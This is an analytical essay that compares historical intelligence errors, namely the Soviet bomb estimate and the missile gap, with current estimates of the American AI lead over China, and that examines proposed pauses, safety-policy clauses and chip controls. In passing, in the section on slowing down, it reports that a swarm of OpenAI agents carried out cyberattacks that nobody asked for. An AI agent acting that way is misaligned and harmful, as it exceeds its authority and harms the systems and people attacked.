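Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project. One of them, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had worked at Los Alamos on implosion, the method of setting off a plutonium bomb. According to the Lyncean Group, the first Soviet bomb may have been very similar to the one the United States dropped on Nagasaki. When the Soviet bomb exploded, Lavrenti Beria, who ran the Soviet project, telephoned an observer who had seen American tests. Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb* reports that Beria first asked whether it had looked like the American one.

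Burr, citing the historian David Holloway, estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. The test came about 46 months before mid-1953, the CIA's most probable date, so spying accounts for roughly a quarter to a half of the CIA's error. Without it, the Soviet Union would have tested a bomb between August 1950 and August 1951, still about two years or more before the CIA's date. The rest of the error must come from the bad estimate of uranium, the American timetable and the low opinion of Soviet industry.

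The CIA's earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb, mid-1950, was only about ten months after the actual test, and espionage could explain all of that error. The estimate that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two is itself a judgement about how they would have done without help, much like estimates of what distillation is worth to Chinese AI developers.

Besides what they learned from spying, Soviet scientists knew from the bombing of Hiroshima that a bomb would work, so they did not risk spending a fortune on something impossible. In June 1945, an American industrialist who had helped build the Manhattan Project's factories told officials he thought the Soviets would need at least ten years to build one type of uranium plant on their own, but could do it in as few as three with all the American information.

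In July 1950, five months after Fuchs had confessed, the CIA still believed that the Soviets had gained nothing from penetrating the Manhattan Project. Much of the public concluded instead that the Soviets had simply stolen the bomb. In October 1949, a congressional committee came up with six explanations, none of which was that Soviet scientists were good at their work. These misjudgments left the United States open to being surprised again. The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon in August 1953, nine months after the first American hydrogen bomb, and the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* describes the timing as another shock.

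The effects of the 1949 error are harder to state than its size. Because American officials didn't expect a Soviet bomb soon, they didn't hurry to rebuild atomic intelligence, and poor intelligence kept their estimates wrong. The surprise then helped to produce NSC 68, an April 1950 government report that called for massive military spending. Some of that spending would have come anyway, since the Soviet bomb was real. But if the government had expected the bomb, it could have chosen its response over several years instead of several months.

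### The missile gap

The next big mistake was instead an overestimate. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A CIA retrospective (1975) traces the "missile gap" controversy to an estimate written in response, which described the Soviet test programme as possibly already on a "crash" basis. Many American officials and experts became convinced that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of ICBMs and could destroy American bombers on the ground.

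The evidence showed that the Soviets could build ICBMs, but not how many they were building. Each agency filled in the number for itself. CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) records what they had projected in 1960, and State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) contains the revised estimate of 21 September 1961:

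| Agency | For mid-1961, projected in 1960 | For mid-1963, projected in 1960 | For 1961, revised | For mid-1963, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 200 | 700 | About 50 | About 250 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 | 10–25 | 75–125 |

The order of the projections matches the agencies' interests. The Air Force operated America's bombers and ICBMs, so a large Soviet force was an argument for a larger Air Force. The Army and Navy competed with it for money. Politicians also had an interest, and John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. But interests explain the differences between the agencies better than the error they shared. Even the Army and Navy, which had reason to doubt the Air Force, projected at least twice as many missiles as the Soviets had, and the CIA, which had no missiles to fund, projected at least six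 times the actual number.

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". But the Soviet Union had probably decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of its first ICBMs, which were powerful but cumbersome, and to wait for a better design. It had meanwhile installed 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe. American analysts had estimated that number correctly but overestimated the number of ICBMs, the missiles that threatened the United States.

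Satellite photographs began to settle the matter in early 1961. According to the encyclopedia article *Missile gap*, the new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, and his deputy went through the photographs themselves and found none of the large launchers that the Soviet ICBM needed. Agents and intercepted messages also helped. But the agencies were still divided in June 1961, when the official estimate included separate positions from the State Department and from Army and Navy intelligence (CIA 1961, contents page).

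A failure to find missiles means little unless analysts know how much of the country they have searched. By September they believed they had good coverage of more than half the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. If the Soviets had built 150 launchers in groups of eight, they would have had about 19 bases, and the search should have found nine or ten. It had found five confirmed or possible bases. The Air Force still argued that the Soviets must have deployed a substantial number of missiles, because the missile had been available early and had tested well.

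Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on the problem at the RAND Corporation, later wrote that the Soviets had just four ICBMs and the United States about 40. The September estimate does not give a figure that low, but it includes the possibility that the Soviets might have been able to fire from only a few launchers, and on either count the United States was ahead.

The American build-up continued anyway, and by 1967 the United States had more than 1,000 ICBMs. Such forces were planned years ahead. According to the State Department's *September 1961*, General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force submitted his recommendations for 1963 to 1967 three days before the revised estimate. There was still some reason to build, because analysts expected the Soviet force to grow quickly once the new missile was ready. But the aim would then be to keep up with a future programme, whereas the original aim had been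 to close a dangerous gap thought to exist already or to be coming soon.

The forum essay *Are you really in a race?* estimates that the scare brought American ICBMs forward by around five years. Khrushchev's boasts had backfired by helping to persuade a richer rival to build the missiles he was short of. In October 1961 McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, revealed in a speech that Washington knew the Soviets were bluffing. The essay suggests that this public correction humiliated Khrushchev and may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later, though that is speculation.

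### Errors that recur

In all three cases, analysts knew more about what a rival could do than about what it had done, and they inferred its progress from its capacity. Germany had the physicists and the uranium, and the Soviet Union had the factories to build hundreds of missiles, but neither had used them as the Americans feared. In 1949 the same reasoning led analysts to underestimate the Soviets, because they believed the Soviets lacked good ore and inferred that they could not have got far.

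Rivals also tended to assume that the other side wanted what they wanted and would pursue it in the same way. Compton expected the Germans to reach the same conclusion about the bomb as the Americans, but they judged that it would take too long to be worth the effort. The Soviets did want missiles, but mainly for use against Europe. According to *Are you really in a race?*, the Soviets made a similar mistake in the 1970s. They assumed that the United States, which had in fact closed its biological weapons programme, would cheat on the treaty banning such weapons, and partly for that reason they built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

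The Soviet bomb was the only case in which analysts ignored copying, and ignoring it made their whole method unreliable. A follower with good spies can skip many of the leader's failed experiments, so the American timetable was a poor guide to the earliest date the Soviets might succeed.

The fourth error was to continue a programme after the original reason for it had gone. By the time the evidence changed, the Manhattan Project and the missile programme had staff, budgets and new uses. Groves had also set a standard of proof that was almost impossible to meet. In January 1944, when British intelligence already doubted that there would be a German bomb, he replied that no one could disregard the danger until every sign of German interest had been explained away. If the Americans had decided in 1942 what evidence would make them reconsider, they might still have continued in 1944, but they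 would have had to state their new reason openly.

We cannot judge from these cases how often estimates are wrong, because the cases are famous for how bad the estimates were. The count of Soviet medium-range missiles was about right, but few people write about it. The cases also don't support a general rule of doubting alarming claims, which would have helped with the missile gap but made the 1949 forecast even worse.

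Anyone can test much of what a rival AI developer has made, which was not true of these weapons. Khrushchev could not have kept up his bluff for four years if the Americans had been able to test one of his missiles. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cites the AI expert Missy Cummings, who warned that AI advances are easy to fake and that rivals might waste a great deal of money trying to match them. This is much less of a danger with open-weight models, which outsiders can check within days.

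Unreleased models are harder to observe than missiles were. Photographs of a data centre show only what a rival could build, as the Belgian uranium did. A finished model is a file on a server, and training it leaves no debris for an aircraft to collect, as a nuclear test does. Goudsmit could read the German physicists' letters only because an army had captured the city, and METR needed Anthropic's permission to read its internal records.

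## Which decisions about AI now depend on an estimated lead, and how do they fail if it is wrong?

People cite the American lead over China when they argue about how fast companies should develop AI, when a company may relax its own safeguards, which chips China may buy, and whether the US can risk regulating AI at all. They sometimes draw opposite conclusions from the same estimate.

### How much can a leader slow down?

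In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Under his plan companies would keep training models, but they would take long enough over each one to make it safe and to let outside evaluators confirm that it is.

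In the passage that Qian criticises, Amodei argues that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party, those projects will pull ahead unless they slow down too.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger, but he puts the gap between American and Chinese models at only six to 12 months, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. If American companies ran at half speed for two years, they would gain one extra year, but Chinese developers that kept their pace would gain 12 months on them, erasing even the longest lead in Amodei's range. This is presumably why he also asks for tighter controls on chips and distillation, and why the last step of his plan is an agreement that includes authoritarian governments.

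Anthropic's own slowdown is much shorter. In November it postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Six weeks is at most a quarter of Amodei's estimate of the lead over China, but about half of a three-month lead over another American company, and he says the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A company that slows down alone will therefore usually fall behind a domestic rival long before it falls behind China. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research is continuing, which should recover some of the lost time.

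### Pausing for five months

Suppose a leader's true lead is equally likely to be three, six or nine months. Both sides normally advance at the same speed, so if the leader stops, the follower needs as many months to catch up as the lead is long. If the leader stops for five months and the follower keeps its pace, there is a one-in-three chance that the lead was only three months and the follower overtakes.

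More generally, over T months the follower gains

T × (f − l) months

on the leader, where f is the follower's pace during the slowdown, as a share of its normal pace, and l is the leader's. In a complete pause, l is zero. Ten months at half speed cost the leader as much as a five-month stop.

The table shows how many months of lead remain after a five-month pause. In the last two rows, the original lead of three, six or nine months is based only on released models.

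| During the pause | Lead was 3 | Lead was 6 | Lead was 9 | Chance of losing the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower keeps its pace | −2 | 1 | 4 | 1 in 3 |
| Follower slows to half its pace | 0.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 | None |
| Follower speeds up by half | −4.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 2 in 3 |
| Follower keeps its pace, but the leader has an unreleased model three weeks ahead | −1.3 | 1.7 | 4.7 | 1 in 3 |
| The same, with an unreleased model two months ahead | 0 | 3 | 6 | None, but 1 in 3 of a tie |

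A five-month pause is dangerous only if the lead is at the short end of the range, a risk that a planner who looked only at the six-month average would miss. The leader's unreleased model helps only if it is far enough ahead. dprkay calculated a lead of roughly three weeks for Anthropic's internal models, and ChinaTalk allows two months for American developers in general. If the follower also has an unreleased model, that cancels some or all of this advantage.

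The follower's pace matters most, and ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers would slow down if American ones did, because they would have less to copy. In the example, the leader keeps some of its three-month lead if the follower drops below 60% of its normal pace. But a follower several months behind would not slow down at once, because it could still learn from the leader's recent releases when the pause began. With the imitation rate of k = 2 from the earlier leader-follower model, its pace over five months would average about two-thirds of normal, still above 60%.

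ChinaTalk also argues that limits on computing power would reduce the lead less than people expect, because each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last. IFP's estimate implies about 3.25 months of lead per doubling of compute, so American companies that gave up half their computing power would lose about three months, but their remaining chips would still outnumber China's by eight to one. Holding finished models back for longer might not reduce the lead at all, because Chinese developers would have to wait for them too. However, longer testing before release does not slow the growth of capabilities inside the company, which is what worries Amodei.

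### Safeguards that depend on competitors

AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out what they will do as their models become more dangerous. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that in the first version of its framework, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. This promise did not depend on any other company's position. Anthropic dropped it in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that Google DeepMind's chief executive had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone.

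Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has three commitments that depend on competitors:

| What Anthropic must know | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
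| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed those competitors' safety, and to delay if it has to |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better protection, which Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The first commitment depends on an estimate of the lead, and it does not bind Anthropic when the lead is in doubt. A company whose lead could be three, six or nine months may not have "clear evidence" that nobody is close behind, so the clause would not require it to delay even if the lead were nine months. Such evidence is rare because rivals keep their newest models private. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information and have to use its judgement.

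The duty also ends when the lead shrinks, yet in formal models of races, full information leads to the deepest cuts in safety when rivals are nearly level. The second commitment is supposed to cover close races, but a single secretive competitor can stop it from taking effect.

Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses while others go on, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do useful safety research. This is persuasive if the others are weeks behind but much less so if they are a year behind, so the case for such clauses also depends on the lead. The policy does not forbid a pause in other circumstances, and Anthropic says it would strongly consider one.

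These clauses may soon matter. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further. METR's estimate of Anthropic's recent speed-up is so uncertain that the true figure could be above or below a doubling. METR and Anthropic may also use different baselines, and something other than automation could have caused the speed-up. Still, Anthropic may have to judge both whether it has crossed the threshold and how far its rivals trail it, with poor evidence on each.

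### Chip controls

Chip controls depend less obviously on the estimate, because people can argue for them whether the lead is short or long. They can say that the US needs stricter controls to protect a short lead, or that a long lead means the controls are working and should stay.

Amodei wants the US to sell no advanced chips to China and to crack down on smuggling. President Trump has kept the controls on the most advanced chips but has been open to selling slightly older ones, such as Nvidia's H200, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. China can retaliate mainly by restricting its supply of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need for products such as precision-guided missiles. In 2025 Beijing agreed to keep supplying them in return for lower tariffs. American data centres also rely on many Chinese components, so a trade fight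 could slow the US, the leader in AI, as well as China.

The relevant forecast for this decision is how large the lead will be once the chips take effect, with and without the sale, rather than how large it is today. A developer that buys chips this winter has to install them and train a model on them, so they affect its position perhaps a year later. Wrongly allowing a sale is also harder to undo than wrongly blocking one, because the US can relax a control that turns out to be too strict but can't recall chips that a Chinese company has already installed. Relaxing a control may not fully undo the mistake, since the buyer may have turned to Chinese suppliers by then.

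### "How you lose the AI race"

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump and formerly his AI czar, uses the same lead to argue against regulation. He responded to Kimi K3 by complaining about politicians who were banning data centres, adding state rules and pushing for federal agencies to approve frontier models in advance. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3, rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He warned that America would watch its lead evaporate if this continued. 80,000 Hours quotes him on another occasion putting the lead at six to nine months and concluding that "every month counts".

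That conclusion also depends on how many months a given rule would delay American developers, and Sacks's argument includes no estimate of this. A rule that slowed them by 2% would set them back about a week a year. A 30% slowdown would set them back more than three and a half months a year and could use up the whole lead within two or three years. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the effect of safety rules is so small that even its direction is uncertain. However, the essay compares that effect with a lead of one to two years, which it derives from a tenfold American advantage in computing power. Measured leads are shorter, so each lost week is a larger share of the lead than the essay implies.

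Kimi K3 was weak evidence for Sacks's view. By his own account, people were still pushing for federal pre-approval, so such a rule could not have slowed the American models that K3 was competing with. In *An open letter to David Sacks*, Marcus accepts that China is closing the gap but denies that American regulation is the reason. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows*, reports that the investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy, while Marcus questioned the value of $1 trillion of American spending on AI. One model cannot be good evidence for all these explanations, and each commentator was probably repeating what they already believed.

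The argument is also older than any measurement of the present lead. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that in 2018, after a privacy scandal at Facebook, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. A company that wants lighter regulation has a reason to make this argument whether its lead is two months or two years. The argument may still be true, but the fact that we hear it often tells us little about the lead.

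### What each mistake costs

If a developer underestimates its lead, it skips safety work it had time for. Suppose it wants to stay at least one month ahead and will use the rest of its lead for testing. If it believes it is three months ahead, it tests for two months. If it is actually nine months ahead, it could have tested for eight.

Governments can make the same mistake. Thorbecke's *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* reports that after Washington responded to Kimi K3 by threatening sanctions and restrictions on Chinese models, 179 start-ups and founders objected in a letter that American companies needed access to those models. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI signed another letter defending open models. A ban based on an exaggerated threat would have taken useful tools from American companies while adding very little security.

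Trying to enlarge a lead that is already sufficient may also provoke the rival. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if the US gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. In an early reaction, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. A newspaper's criticism doesn't show that the Chinese government has changed its spending. But the missile gap shows that an exaggerated threat can lead to a real build-up, and Chinese planners could misjudge American intentions as badly as Americans misjudged Soviet ones.

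If the leader instead overestimates its lead, it may pause for too long, or neglect its defences against theft and distillation because nobody seems close enough to benefit. It may also discover the mistake late. In the example, a leader that was really three months ahead loses its lead after three months, but if the follower takes two more months to release its new model, the pause ends before the leader finds out. The surprise then tends to cause the opposite mistake of overestimating the rival, as the unexpected Soviet bomb of 1949 did.

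A five-month pause with a one-in-three chance of losing the lead is worthwhile if its safety benefit is more than a third of the harm from losing the lead. People who agree about the lead can still disagree about the pause, because they disagree about what would happen if China took the lead. Amodei thinks an authoritarian state that got ahead would be a grave danger. Bauschard thinks Amodei asserts this more than he demonstrates it, and asks how a small advantage in models would produce military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter.

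The known measurement errors, such as relying on public tests and leaving out unreleased models, mostly make the American lead look smaller than it is. An unnecessary rush is therefore somewhat more likely than an overlong pause, at least among people who rely on the published figures, but this doesn't show which mistake would do more harm.

### Will any lead feel large enough?

Qian argues that better measurements would not resolve the disagreement over pacing. Evaluations consistently put China months behind, yet many Americans feel that it is catching up or winning. She thinks this is because they mistake other Chinese strengths for frontier capability. Some of these strengths are inputs, namely talent, electricity and data. Others come after a model is built, such as how widely people use it and how much revenue it earns.

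Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Qian cites this figure in reply to people who point to prominent researchers who returned to China from the US, such as Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin. She adds that Chinese developers pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones and have fewer chips for researchers to experiment with. This is good evidence against a mass return, but it leaves out the growing number of researchers who never left China.

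China's larger electricity supply does not make up for its shortage of chips, and Qian adds that industry uses almost two-thirds of the power. She also argues that China's surveillance and huge internet companies give it less of a data advantage than many people assume. Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, and outsiders cannot collect what people post on closed platforms such as WeChat, so developers in both countries train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet. That text matters less than it used to, because pretraining's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute has fallen from 67% in early 2024 to a projected 7% in late 2026. But companies that own closed platforms, such as Tencent and ByteDance, can still train on their own data, which may give them an advantage that smaller Chinese developers lack.

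Qian concludes that "get ahead first" could become a permanent excuse for not regulating the pace of AI. If every Chinese strength counts as a reason to want a longer lead, no measured lead will be long enough. Trying to extend the lead can also speed up other developers. Amodei concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that being ahead accelerates the whole field, and the blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's race to the front draws others into racing.

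The best reply to Qian is that benchmarks measure models that developers have already trained, while a decision to slow down concerns the next year or two. Talent and electricity are weak evidence of how advanced China is today, but they could affect how fast it improves. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3 surprised people who had relied on earlier scores. Someone who worries about a coming acceleration can therefore accept all of Qian's measurements and still want a longer lead.

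This reply is right about inputs in general, but all of them have to be counted. Chips are the scarcest input, and American developers have far more of them than Chinese developers do. If inputs are the best guide to the next two years, the US has the advantage, unless China gets many more chips than expected or finds a way to need far fewer.

A second reply is that pausing too long is worse than pausing too briefly, because a leader can pause again but may never regain a lost lead. Suppose the best estimate of the lead is seven months, with a standard deviation of two. The chance that the true lead is under five months is then 16%. If losing the lead would be ten times as bad as a five-month pause would be good, any chance above 10% is too high, and the leader should not pause that long. But the same reasoning can also support slowing down, because a catastrophe caused by rushing is irreversible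 too.

The greater harm from one kind of error justifies a safety margin, but not an unlimited one. With the same uncertainty, a government willing to accept a 5% chance of losing the lead would need an estimated lead of a little over eight months before a five-month pause. People could answer the question Qian asked in Washington, how far ahead is far enough, in this way, but they would have to state how long they want to slow down, how uncertain they are and how much risk they will accept. Those who refuse to name a sufficient lead are not relying on an estimate.

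### Is China running the same race?

All this assumes that China wants what the leading American companies want, which is to build AI far more capable than people as soon as possible. President Trump also believes that everyone is competing for the same thing. He rejected Amodei's proposal on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*).

The usual evidence that China is trying to win an AI race is a 2017 plan from its State Council, or cabinet, which set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer traces American fears of losing such a race to this plan and argues that the idea of a race may rest on a misreading of Chinese priorities. The goal could refer to many kinds of leadership, including having the most robots in factories. The plan also predates ChatGPT by five years, so it is weak evidence about a race to superintelligence now.

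Astral Codex Ten describes a different strategy, which observers call "fast follow". China would spend about ten years catching up in chip production and accept that its models will lag in the meantime. It would try to win on applications by putting somewhat weaker AI into factories, drones and weapons, while the best American models run in data centres answering questions. Astral Codex Ten infers that Chinese leaders don't really believe in superintelligence, because if they did, a lag of a year or two would alarm them.

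This inference is weaker than the description of the strategy. A country that cannot get enough chips has to accept a lag whatever its leaders believe, and they would naturally present it as a choice. China's treatment of Nvidia's H200 chips is better evidence. NDTV reports that Beijing has avoided buying them to develop its own industry. A government that thought the next two years would be decisive would probably take the best chips it could get, so Beijing seems to value self-sufficiency over speed, at least for now.

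Chinese companies may have different aims from their government. DeepSeek's founder has complained about China's habit of following others, and several Chinese developers rent American chips abroad to keep up. These companies would continue to improve their models during an American pause, whatever the 2017 plan was meant to achieve. Evidence about the government's aims therefore changes the estimated harm from losing the lead much more than the chance of losing it. If Beijing mainly wants productive factories, a Chinese model that ranked first for a few months would do less harm than Amodei fears.

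China's aims can also change, and the US is giving it reasons to reconsider them. American officials describe AI as a contest that one country will win, and Amodei wants the US lead to be as large as possible. If the Chinese government came to believe them, it could put far more money and chips behind a few developers, making a pause planned around its present priorities riskier than it looks now.

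### Rules that need less precision

Some ways of deciding when to slow down depend less on knowing the exact lead:

| Rule | What someone has to measure | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards fixed by capability | What the developer's own model can do | A competitor ignores the rule and gains an advantage |
| Verified mutual limits | Whether each side is complying | One side cheats where nobody can inspect it |
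| A pause with checkpoints | Whether the follower has come close | The warning arrives too late |
| Security work | Nothing about the rival | It may take time from other safety work |

Anthropic's original policy based safeguards on capability. Under this approach, a developer tests its own model, which it can do far better than it can judge a rival's, and adds protections when the model crosses a threshold. Anthropic abandoned the strict version because it would have bound only Anthropic. A law would remove this objection within one country. Amodei now proposes legislation that would let regulators block a dangerous model regardless of who is ahead. OpenAI's leaders have suggested that developers agree on flexible limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. Neither proposal would settle what to do about developers in countries that did not join.

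Mutual limits avoid that problem if each side can check the other. Inside the US, the evaluators now working at Anthropic and OpenAI could confirm that the companies were keeping to an agreed pace, though Amodei notes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. The US and China have no similar arrangement. The two governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which would help after an accident but would not reveal whether a developer had secretly sped up. An estimate of the lead would still matter, because the size of the lead determines how much a country could lose before it discovered that the other was cheating.

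A leader can also act alone and adjust its pause as it learns about the follower's progress. In the five-month example, suppose it resumes as soon as its lead falls to one month. If it can see the follower's position immediately, it pauses for two months if its lead was three, and for the full five months otherwise. It keeps the lead in both cases without having to know beforehand which one it is in. If it learns of the follower's progress two months late, a leader that was three months ahead pauses for four months and ends up one month behind, compared with two months behind under a fixed plan. Frequent tests of the follower's models would therefore help more than a more exact estimate on the day the pause began, provided that the leader could restart quickly.

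Some safety work is worth doing however large or small the lead is, because it also protects the lead. During its six-week delay, Anthropic is moving its most sensitive training to highly restricted computing clusters, and it has fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems. If this work prevents even one theft of a model's weights, it could preserve far more than six weeks of the company's lead.
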